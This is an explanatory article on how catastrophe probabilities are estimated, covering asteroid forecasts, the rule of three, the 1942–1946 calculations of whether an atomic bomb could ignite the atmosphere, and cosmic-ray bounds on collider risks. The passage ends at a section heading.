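# Expert Estimates and Calculated Probabilities of Technological Catastrophe

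## What a probability of catastrophe means and where the numbers come from

A technological catastrophe is a very large disaster caused by a technology, through accident or misuse. Examples include a reactor meltdown, a pandemic that starts in a laboratory and, at the extreme, human extinction. Engineers, scientists and governments often describe such dangers with a probability. Some of these numbers are calculated probabilities, derived from a theory, a model or data by stated steps that others can check. Others are expert estimates, which a person makes by judgement, with or without written reasons. Either kind can appear as a percentage or as "one in a million", so readers cannot tell from a number's form which kind it is.

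The following two statements each specify an event, a deadline and a probability. Discover's *Chances of City-Killer Asteroid Impacting the Moon Raised* reports that the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth in December 2032 peaked at 3.1% in February 2025. In 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than a 50% chance of surviving to the end of the century.

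Asteroid forecasts show very clearly how a calculated probability works, though an asteroid is not a technology. Telescope observations fix an asteroid's orbit only approximately, so astronomers work out the range of places where it could be on a given date and calculate how much of that range the Earth covers. If, to simplify, the range is a strip 100 Earth-widths long and every spot on it is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. If new observations shorten the strip to 25 widths and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 4%. If the next observations leave a strip that misses the Earth, the chance falls to zero. Scientific American explained the rise and fall in much the same way and gave the asteroid Apophis as an example. Its calculated chance of hitting the Earth in 2029 climbed to 2.7% after its discovery in 2004 and then dropped to zero. The chance for asteroid 2024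 YR4 also rose and then fell. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reported that it was down to 0.004% by the end of February 2025.

Rees's book discusses many dangers at length, but it has no comparable procedure for turning them into his 50% figure. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) classes the figure among individual opinions given without clear reasoning. Readers can infer that a well-informed scientist was very worried, which is worth knowing, but they cannot tell what discovery would have moved the figure to 20%, or whether an equally well-informed colleague would have said 5%.

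### Frequency, chance and belief

The 3.1% for asteroid 2024 YR4 was a measure of what people knew, as Rees's number was, so it is not quite right to call the first objective and the second subjective. The asteroid was on one path all along, and it was always going to hit or miss. After ruling out an impact with Earth, astronomers still gave it a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon, until the James Webb Space Telescope observed it again in February 2026 and they ruled that out too. NASA (2026) stressed that the estimate had changed because knowledge of the orbit had improved, not because the orbit had shifted.

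One meaning of probability is frequency, the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have. This definition works well for house fires and car crashes but poorly for events that happen only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that a coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair the coin is. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted this consequence and held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning. On that view, the probability of a nuclear war in 2032 has no meaning either.

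Another meaning is physical chance, a property of the thing itself. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, whether or not anyone is watching and even if it is the only radium atom in existence. Physical chance can therefore apply to a single case, but only where a theory supplies the number, and no theory does that for wars or the behaviour of institutions.

The remaining meaning is degree of belief, also called subjective probability. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later Bruno de Finetti, linked it to betting. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the asteroid hits. If 3 cents is the price at which a person would either buy or sell the ticket, that person's probability of a hit is 3%. A person can have a subjective probability for an event that has never happened.

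Such beliefs still have to obey rules. Imagine someone who gives a 10% chance to a nuclear war that starts by accident and 10% to one that starts on purpose, but only 15% to a nuclear war of either sort. (Assume that at most one war happens, and that it cannot be both.) A bookmaker sells this person a ticket on each sort of war for 10 cents and buys from them a ticket on "either sort" for 15 cents, with each ticket paying a dollar if its event happens. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the person loses 5 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and people can avoid one by holding probabilities that add up properly, which philosophers call coherent. In 1954 Leonard Savage reached a similar conclusion without bookmakers, proving that anyone whose preferences among options meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they had a definite probability for each event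 and a definite value for each outcome. Deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster then already involves a probability, even if nobody writes it down.

De Finetti wrote in a 1974 preface, quoted in the blog post *Probability Does Not Exist Part III*, that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". He was rejecting the idea that probability exists in the world as a length or a mass does.

Coherence is a weak requirement, though. One person can put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 90%, and both can be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a strict subjectivist has no standard for telling good probabilities from absurd ones. Ramsey proposed one, using toadstools as his example. If a person habitually judges yellow toadstools unwholesome, the best probability for them to hold is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. This match between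 stated probabilities and how often things happen is now called calibration, and it works well for toadstools because there are many of them.

### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, doubted that a number for a one-off event means much. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. One of Knight's examples of risk is champagne production, where some bottles always burst, but the share is nearly constant, so the maker treats the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight's example of uncertainty is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer may feel 70% confident, but there is no set of similar enough decisions from which to work out how often such confidence is justified. Knight objected that such an estimate "has the same form as a probability judgment" but no class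 of cases behind it.

In *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of nearly the same name, Keynes (1937) wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for a European war or for the price of copper twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know," he wrote. The war began two and a half years later, but that does not establish what the right probability would have been in February 1937, or whether there was one.

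The two sides are closer than they look. Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage show that a person can hold a probability for a unique event and which rules it has to follow. None of that makes the number a good guide, and this is what Knight and Keynes were denying. Keynes also granted that people must act anyway, and that they behave as if they had done the sum. (How to choose when the sum is not available is a question for decision theory.)

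Knight also held that the line between measurable and unmeasurable is a matter of degree, and that even when the events are all different, it may be possible to collect many judgements by the same person and see how often they were right. Forecasting tournaments do this today, grading the answers with formulas called scoring rules. They measure how good a person is at estimating probabilities, and there is sometimes data on that even when there is none on the event itself. It is unclear how far a person's record on questions like next year's elections carries over to questions about the end of civilisation.

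### Records, models and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster has basically only three ways to convince a sceptic: point to a record of similar cases, derive the probability from a theory or model, or offer a judgement.

Estimating a probability from the record requires a reference class, the set of past cases from which to take the frequency. The choice of class is rarely obvious. A man who wants to know his chance of reaching 80 gets different answers from the classes of all men, non-smokers and philosophy professors, and he belongs to all three. A badly chosen class can mislead. Knight repeated a statistician's example in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the population of the United States. This did not mean that the Philippines were healthier, since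 the general population included infants and the old. A new technology may have no reference class at all, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the record as a basis for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. Somebody can always make up a class from loosely similar cases, such as species that more capable species wiped out or past inventions that people feared, but the estimate then depends mostly on which cases are counted as similar.

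Models get around a missing record by breaking an unprecedented event into steps that do have precedents. The tool for this is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The chance that A and B both happen equals the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

To take invented figures, if a laboratory has a 1 in 500 chance each year of infecting a worker with a dangerous virus, and 1 in 10 such infections would start a pandemic, the yearly chance of a pandemic by this route is 1 in 5,000. Engineers use fault trees to do the same kind of calculation on a much larger scale for reactors and spacecraft. Readers also need to know what a published number is conditional on, because "a 10% chance of disaster if the machine is built" is a different claim from "a 10% chance of disaster". Beard and colleagues treat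 most published figures as resting on the unstated condition that people will keep guarding against the danger about as much as they do now.

Real estimates mix the three sources, and they involve judgement even when the method looks mechanical. The clearest example concerns experiments that make influenza viruses more transmissible in order to study them. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of a pandemic from this work, and so did Ron Fouchier. Both sides multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread. According to Beard and colleagues, their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, which is a factor of more than ten million. The multiplication was correct in both calculations, but the two sides disagreed about the inputs, such as which past accidents were still relevant to a modern laboratory.

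Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They found that 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, with no direct reference to specific models, data or arguments. Six years later, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) still found little empirical evidence behind experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, but accepted that their judgement may be the best evidence available.

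### What a clean record can support

Often the record consists of nothing going wrong. Statisticians have a simple way of working out how much comfort to take from that.

Suppose a technology has run n times without an accident, and each run carries the same unknown chance p of one, independently of the others. The chance of getting through a single run safely is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through all n is

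(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were large, such a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Now look for the value of p at which the luck becomes too much to believe, taking "too much" by convention to mean a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and the right-hand side is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

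p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations, and said it was valid for n above 30. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can claim, with 95% confidence, a death rate of at most 1%. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were higher than 1%, 300 operations without a death would occur less than one time in twenty.

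The result is an upper bound, a value that the true probability is argued not to exceed, rather than an estimate of that probability. Beard and colleagues give an example in which an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of striking the Earth each year. A century of records would most likely show no strikes (the chance of that is about two in three). The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3% a year, which is correct but more than seven times the true probability.

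Mistaking a bound for an estimate leads to bad decisions. If one machine has run 30 times without an accident and another 3,000 times, their bounds are 10% and 0.1%. Someone who reads these as estimates will conclude that the newer machine is a hundred times as dangerous, when the only known difference is that it has been tested less. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that a bound chosen out of caution can backfire in this way when it is used in a decision, and advises being candid instead of conservative, which means starting from a probability distribution that reflects everything already known about the danger and then updating it on the clean record. This does produce an estimate, but the estimate depends on the starting distribution. For the surgeon with 300 safe operations, a traditional formula that treats every death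 rate as equally likely beforehand gives 1 in 302, while another standard starting distribution, also meant to be neutral, gives about 1 in 600 from the same data.

People misread ranges too. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite a calculation that put the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. They observe that policymakers and journalists tend either to repeat the middle or one end of such a range as a prediction, or to conclude from its width that nobody knows anything and the matter can wait. Rowe and Beard think the second reaction is backwards, because if the evidence cannot rule out a probability of 7% a year, that is a reason to pay attention.

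The rule of three also shows that a clean record is weak evidence that a risk is very small. To support a claim that a catastrophe has less than a one in a million chance each year, 3/n must be below one in a million, which requires more than three million years without a catastrophe under constant conditions. The 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war support only an upper bound of about 3.7% a year, and even that assumes that 1962 and 2026 were equally dangerous. Pooling records helps with small accidents, since a thousand identical machines build up a thousand machine-years every year, though they would still need three thousand years to support the one in a million bound. Pooling does not help with a disaster that would strike the whole world, because there is only one world to observe. Anyone who claims a one in a million risk for a new technology must therefore be relying on something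 besides the technology's own record.

### Four tests

A reader who meets a probability of catastrophe can ask four things about it.

**Can others check the steps?** Others can check the asteroid calculation from the observations onward, but Rees's figure has no steps to check. The influenza dispute shows that checkable steps are not enough to settle a probability, though outsiders can at least find the input that the two sides disagree about.

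**Has the method been tested on known outcomes?** The safe passage of one asteroid is weak evidence for the 3.1% estimate, since a 3.1% risk should end in a miss about 97 times out of 100. The same mechanics also predicts where asteroids will appear in the sky, and its success in those predictions, which astronomers constantly check against observations, is much stronger evidence. Expert judgements can be tested similarly, using the experts' track record on questions that have since been settled.

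**Does the number change with evidence?** The asteroid's estimated chance of hitting Earth fell from 3.1% to 0.004% within a month, for reasons astronomers could describe in advance. A figure that stays the same whatever happens, or changes only with the mood of the person stating it, gives a reader little information about the world.

**Does the estimate include the chance that it is wrong?** The asteroid calculation accounts for measurement error but not for argument failure, meaning a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic behind the result. The possibility of such a mistake hardly matters at 3.1%, but it matters a great deal for a claimed risk of one in a billion, because the chance that somebody has made a mistake is probably far larger than one in a billion.

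## Calculating from physical law whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, asked whether a bomb might set fire to the air. Nobody had ever exploded one, so they had to work out the answer from nuclear physics.

The question came up in July 1942 at Berkeley, where Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, had gathered a small group of theorists. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. The first atomic bombs would release energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but the group was also discussing a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion would make light nuclei fuse, or join together. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published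 in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Teller came in one day and asked whether the same heat could start fusion in the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release a lot of energy, and if each fusion heated the neighbouring air enough to cause more, the reaction could spread around the world.

Oppenheimer took the possibility of igniting the atmosphere seriously enough to catch a train to Michigan, where Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, was at his holiday home. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports from Compton's memoir that the two men thought they would need further experiments to be sure. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Compton's recollection that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

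Meanwhile Bethe, who had worked out a few years earlier how fusion powers the stars, checked whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He told Horgan that he found it "incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back from Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, and that he said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". According to a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bethe went away, came back an hour later and said "rubbish". All of these accounts are recollections or retellings from decades later, and none includes the calculation.

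### The 1946 report

The calculation that outsiders can check is in Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They finished it in August 1946, and it stayed secret until the 1970s.

A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The calculation compares these two rates using a safety factor, which is the ratio of the losses to the gains. The reaction dies out if the safety factor is above 1 and can grow if it is below 1.

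For the gains, they needed to know how often nitrogen nuclei would fuse at a given temperature and how much energy each fusion would release:

energy gained per nucleus per second = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The cross section, σ, is the target area that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over all the nuclei's approach speeds at that temperature, and the ½ appears because each reaction uses up two nuclei. The MeV (a million electronvolts) is a unit of energy that nuclear physicists also use for temperature, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees.

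The weak point was σ, which nobody had measured for two nitrogen nuclei. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They set σ at 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), roughly the size of the nuclei, as if every pair that touched would react. By comparison, the measured cross sections for neutrons hitting nitrogen peaked at about an eighth of a barn. In one version of the calculation they kept σ at 2 barns at all energies, ignoring the electric repulsion that stops most slow nuclei from touching. In the other they let the chance of a reaction fall at low energies, following George Gamow's theory of how particles can pass through the barrier this repulsion creates.

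The three physicists also exaggerated the energy released by assuming that every reaction produced the full 17.7 MeV. Two nitrogen nuclei release that much when they turn into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), but many of the reactions would release less. They also considered hydrogen, since a bomb over the sea might throw up huge clouds of steam, and concluded that hydrogen reactions would add no more than they had already allowed for by exaggerating the nitrogen ones.

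The hot region loses energy through its electrons. In air this hot, electrons have separated from their atoms and gain energy from collisions with nuclei. When an electron is deflected by a nucleus, it emits X-rays known as bremsstrahlung, or "braking radiation". Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes the hot region instead of sustaining the reaction. The electrons reach a temperature at which they radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it, and this balance determines the rate of loss.

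Losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But the safety factor fell quickly as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which the report's abstract calls the "only disquieting feature". At that temperature, each nitrogen nucleus would gain about 1.3 million MeV a second on average and lose about 2.1 million. Since the gain is proportional to σ, a true cross section of 3.2 barns instead of 2 would have eliminated the margin.

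The narrow margin of 1.6 applies only if something has already heated the air to more than 100 billion degrees (10 MeV). Heating a small pocket of air would not be enough. The alpha particles carry off most of the reaction's energy and travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so many would escape a smaller fireball and lose their energy in the cold air around it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that heating a sphere with a radius of 57 metres to this temperature would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air, and they thought at most 1% would.

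The first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, released about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, from the fission of roughly one kilogram of material. The bomb was too small to ignite the atmosphere by a factor of more than a million if all its energy were transferred to the air, and by a factor of more than a hundred million if only 1% were.

The three physicists also considered reactions that produce carbon and oxygen nuclei instead of alpha particles. These heavier nuclei stop within about 7 metres, so a much smaller fireball would contain them, but the reaction releases less energy and the safety factor is correspondingly larger. A gigantic bomb would not overcome the energy losses either, because X-rays leaving a very large fireball take more energy from its hot electrons, through the inverse Compton effect, and the losses grow. The physicists warned, however, that a hydrogen bomb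 might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because less of its energy turns into radiation inside the bomb.

They concluded that it would be "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread. But they wrote that some "less simple mode of burning" might still be possible, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. They called further work highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

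The result is a ratio of energies, not a probability. To turn it into a probability, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller would have had to judge how likely each possible value of σ was, do the same for every other input, and estimate the chance that they had overlooked a mode of burning. Astronomers can judge how likely each input value is for an asteroid because they know how large telescope errors usually are. Nobody had comparable knowledge about nitrogen fusion in 1946, so the three used extreme values and showed that the fire would still go out.

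### What anyone had calculated before the test

The Trinity test was on 16 July 1945, thirteen months before the report LA-602. Later accounts sometimes reverse this order. *Forestalling atmospheric ignition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the report to six months before the test, which would make it the calculation used to approve the test.

Less is certain about the work done by July 1945. Bethe had made his calculation in 1942. He also told Horgan that Teller later put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos, and that "one or two very good papers" came out of it. At least one of these may date from the war, since a reference survives to an unpublished 1943 report on the subject by Konopinski and Teller. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote that energy losses would exceed production at any temperature, which is the argument of LA-602, but his history dates from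 1947. The physicists probably had the main argument before Trinity, but how far they had worked it out, and with what cross section, is uncertain.

In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was not "the remotest possibility" that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He added that in his opinion the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive for making it look safe by comparison. But he had helped do the calculations, and his letter, written three months after the test, is less confident about the test than Bethe's later statements. Wiescher and Langanke likewise point out that the physicists could not call ignition impossible, because they had no measured cross sections.

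People at the test site do not seem to have been very worried. Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, and Bethe remembered worrying only that a part he had helped design would fail. But James Conant, a senior scientific administrator of the bomb project, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Three in a million

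The number most people attach to this episode comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday supplement, in which the novelist Pearl Buck recounted a conversation with Compton. Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had turned out to be more than about three in a million. She added, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage.

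Three in a million is the most risk that Compton would accept, and the calculated risk is a separate, unstated number that was supposedly a little lower. There is good reason to doubt that second number, because neither LA-602 nor anything Bethe described contains a probability, and it would be a strange coincidence if a nuclear physics calculation landed just under a limit chosen beforehand. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who had never seen the detailed calculations. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

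The figure soon lost its context. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited it in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article warning that a bomb might still ignite the air or the sea. By 2001 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, trying to find out what had happened, had collected several conflicting versions of the story, including one in which the odds "were set at three in one million (how? who?)" (*Igniting the atmosphere ref*, 2001). In an addendum to the Bethe interview, Horgan says Compton approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than "one in three million". This version presents the limit as a calculated result and makes it nine times smaller. More recently the physicist Max Tegmark named a proposed measure of AI risk the "Compton constant".

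Bethe replied to Dudley in 1976, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." If he meant the air itself, he was right that probability didn't apply, since physical law already determined whether it would ignite, just as it determined the path of the asteroid 2024 YR4. But a person can still be more or less sure that a calculation is correct, and Bethe's own word for his 1942 result was "unlikely". Compton's limit makes sense as a requirement for how confident the physicists had to be in their calculation, though there is no sign that anyone worked out whether they had met it.

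### Bridgman's objection and Bethe's answer

In early 1946 the US Navy was preparing to test atomic bombs in the Pacific, including one under water. Percy Bridgman, who won that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that he worried the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. But he argued that even the best mind "has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" far beyond known territory, and that the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He also feared that if the public later learned that the scientists had relied on flimsy evidence, it would turn against science altogether.

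The director of Los Alamos forwarded the letter to the head of the Manhattan Project on 13 March. Two days later the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an article in which Bethe (1946) answered the scientists who had been writing to him about this. He may have had Bridgman in mind, but much of the article covers new material. The firing mechanism and other inert parts of a bomb weigh many times as much as the material that explodes, and they absorb heat, so the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centres of ordinary stars. The nuclei around a bomb therefore collide at lower energies than physicists use in the laboratory, where Gamow's theory had passed every test with light nuclei.

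Bethe then calculated how far such reactions are from causing an explosion. Even at 20 million degrees, protons take millions of years to use up the carbon in a star, which is too slow by a factor of at least 10¹⁴. In water at that temperature, the most likely reactions would have to be at least 10²⁶ times stronger to replace the energy lost as radiation. The main possible source of error in such an estimate was a resonance, a particular energy at which nuclei react far more readily than usual. Bethe assumed the strongest resonance possible, and the reactions were still too weak by many powers of ten.

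The margin of 1.6 in LA-602 is much smaller than Bethe's, mainly because of temperature, though the two margins also concern different reactions. Bethe calculated for temperatures that a bomb might conceivably produce. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted a result that held at any temperature, so they went up to one about a hundred thousand times hotter than the air around a real bomb.

Bethe also cited evidence from stars, which contain plenty of the elements found in air and water. If those elements reacted violently at any temperature up to 20 million degrees, they would already have done so in stars. He called this evidence only supplementary, because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also come from theory. He wrote that a fresh check would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb.

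This is a strong answer to Bridgman's first point because it shows that conditions in the air around a bomb are less extreme than those inside a star. It is a weaker answer to his second, because if some small doubt remains, physics cannot determine who is entitled to accept it for everyone else.

### Later checks

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee did the further work in the 1950s, building an accelerator to measure fusion between nitrogen nuclei and between oxygen nuclei. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly what the measurements were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed, so the guess had erred on the safe side, as intended.

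Much larger explosions followed Trinity. The largest, the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba of 1961, released the energy of 50 million tons of TNT, about 2,500 times as much. Since it did not ignite the air, a bomb the size of Trinity almost certainly cannot. The rule of three understates the evidence from a handful of safe tests because it assumes they were all equally dangerous.

Dudley had asked for someone to redo the calculations on a modern computer. Inside Science reports that the director of Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, told the government that ignition was "completely impossible". In 1979 two physicists there, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a fuller study, which calculated the conditions needed for a nuclear detonation to travel indefinitely through a planet's air or oceans. The air could not sustain one under any circumstances. The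 oceans could do so only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, and even then igniting them would take the energy of 20 million megatons of TNT, or 400,000 Tsar Bombas. A result like this is easier to trust than a bare "impossible" because it specifies which facts about the Earth would have to be different.

### How much of this was available in July 1945

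Before Trinity, physicists already had the theory and the evidence from the stars, which Bethe and Teller had both studied before the war. Bethe had done his estimate, and Konopinski had probably done at least part of his. Even with an absurdly high value for the missing cross section, the bomb would have been far too small to heat enough air.

Nobody from outside checked the physicists' reasoning. Ord points out that this was less external review than an ordinary academic paper gets, and that the physicists wanted the bomb to go ahead. He also argues that the chance of a major error should have been below 1%, and doubts that it was, since Los Alamos badly miscalculated the power of its Castle Bravo test in 1954. He thinks the project could have done better even in secret by assigning one team to make the strongest case against the test and another to work through the problem independently.

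The comparison with Castle Bravo is a little harsh, because predicting a bomb's power is more delicate than showing that something falls short by a factor of a million. But Ord is right about the kind of error to worry about. Assuming a very high cross section protects against an error in the cross section, but not against overlooking a process entirely, and in July 1945 secrecy kept outsiders from checking for one.

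## Using nature's record to bound the risk of particle colliders

A particle collider accelerates beams of subatomic particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Two colliders have caused most of the public alarm. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, started up in 2008. Bethe had used evidence from stars to supplement his calculation about the atomic bomb, but the safety reviews of the colliders relied much more heavily on evidence of that kind.

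The alarm about RHIC began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter about black holes with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that Wilczek tried to calm fears about black holes but also mentioned another possibility, lumps of matter called strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a surge of media inquiries followed anyway. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

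One of the three possible disasters they considered was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if it isn't, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Another was the strangelet, which would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks that make up ordinary nuclei. Nobody has ever seen one. But if strangelets were more stable than ordinary matter and negatively charged, one could attract and absorb nucleus after nucleus until it had turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

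The remaining fear was a microscopic black hole that settled inside the Earth and slowly swallowed it.

### From a count of collisions to a bound

Cosmic rays are particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei, and some have far more energy than any collider can supply. They have been hitting the Earth, the Moon, the stars and each other for billions of years. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees used cosmic rays to study vacuum decay. If a collision like those in a collider could start a bubble of vacuum decay, a cosmic ray would probably have started one long ago, and it would have reached us by now.

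If N such collisions have happened in nature without a disaster, the chance of a disaster is at most about 3/N per collision, by the rule of three. A collider that makes n collisions therefore has a risk of at most about 3n/N. Physicists usually simplify this to n/N.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the report that Brookhaven had asked for, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay. Hut and Rees had found about 10⁴⁷ past collisions between heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy, close enough for their effects to have reached us. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, so the ratio gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The count of past collisions is for iron nuclei. Gold is much rarer in cosmic rays, and counting only gold raises the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

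Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. This is equivalent to running the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times, and the Earth has survived. But by the rule of three, 100,000 safe programmes only bound the risk from the next one at about 3 in 100,000, which is little reassurance when the whole planet is at stake. Larger targets give tighter bounds. The Sun has been through the equivalent of a billion LHC programmes, and all the stars in the visible universe together about 10³¹.

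### Fast and slow products

These bounds hold only if natural collisions are as dangerous as artificial ones, but the products of the two can differ in speed. A cosmic ray usually hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head on, so the product may be almost at rest.

Speed could matter a lot for a strangelet, though it makes no difference to a vacuum bubble. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit another nucleus, but one moving at less than about a tenth of the speed of light would have a fair chance of staying intact, stopping in the concrete around the collider and starting to absorb nuclei. The Moon might therefore have survived only because every strangelet that cosmic rays made there was moving too fast to stay intact.

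Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that occasionally collide head on in space with nearly equal energies, as nuclei do in a collider. From the measured flux of cosmic rays, they estimated how often two lead nuclei, which are similar to gold, collide this way at RHIC's energy or above. Any slow strangelets would stay roughly where they formed and accumulate in interstellar gas for ten billion years, until some of that gas collapsed into new stars. If p is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet, a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × p of them on average.

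A strangelet would convert such a star into strange matter in something like 130 years, releasing about a hundred times the visible and kinetic energy of a supernova. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae every thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if a new kind had added half as many again. For a galaxy of 25 billion stars, this means that p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so

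10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁻⁹

or 2 in a billion per year of operation.

Dar and his colleagues made pessimistic assumptions, for example that only nuclei as heavy as lead or gold could produce strangelets. They also considered stars that take far longer to convert, which weakened the bound by up to a factor of a hundred. The method gives a much weaker bound for the LHC, which also collides lead nuclei, at about 30 times RHIC's energy. Natural collisions at that energy are so rare that the safety margin shrinks by a factor of about 50,000, which would make the bound roughly 1 in 10,000 per year. Dar and his colleagues advised finding a better argument before the machine started.

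### How similar the natural collisions have to be

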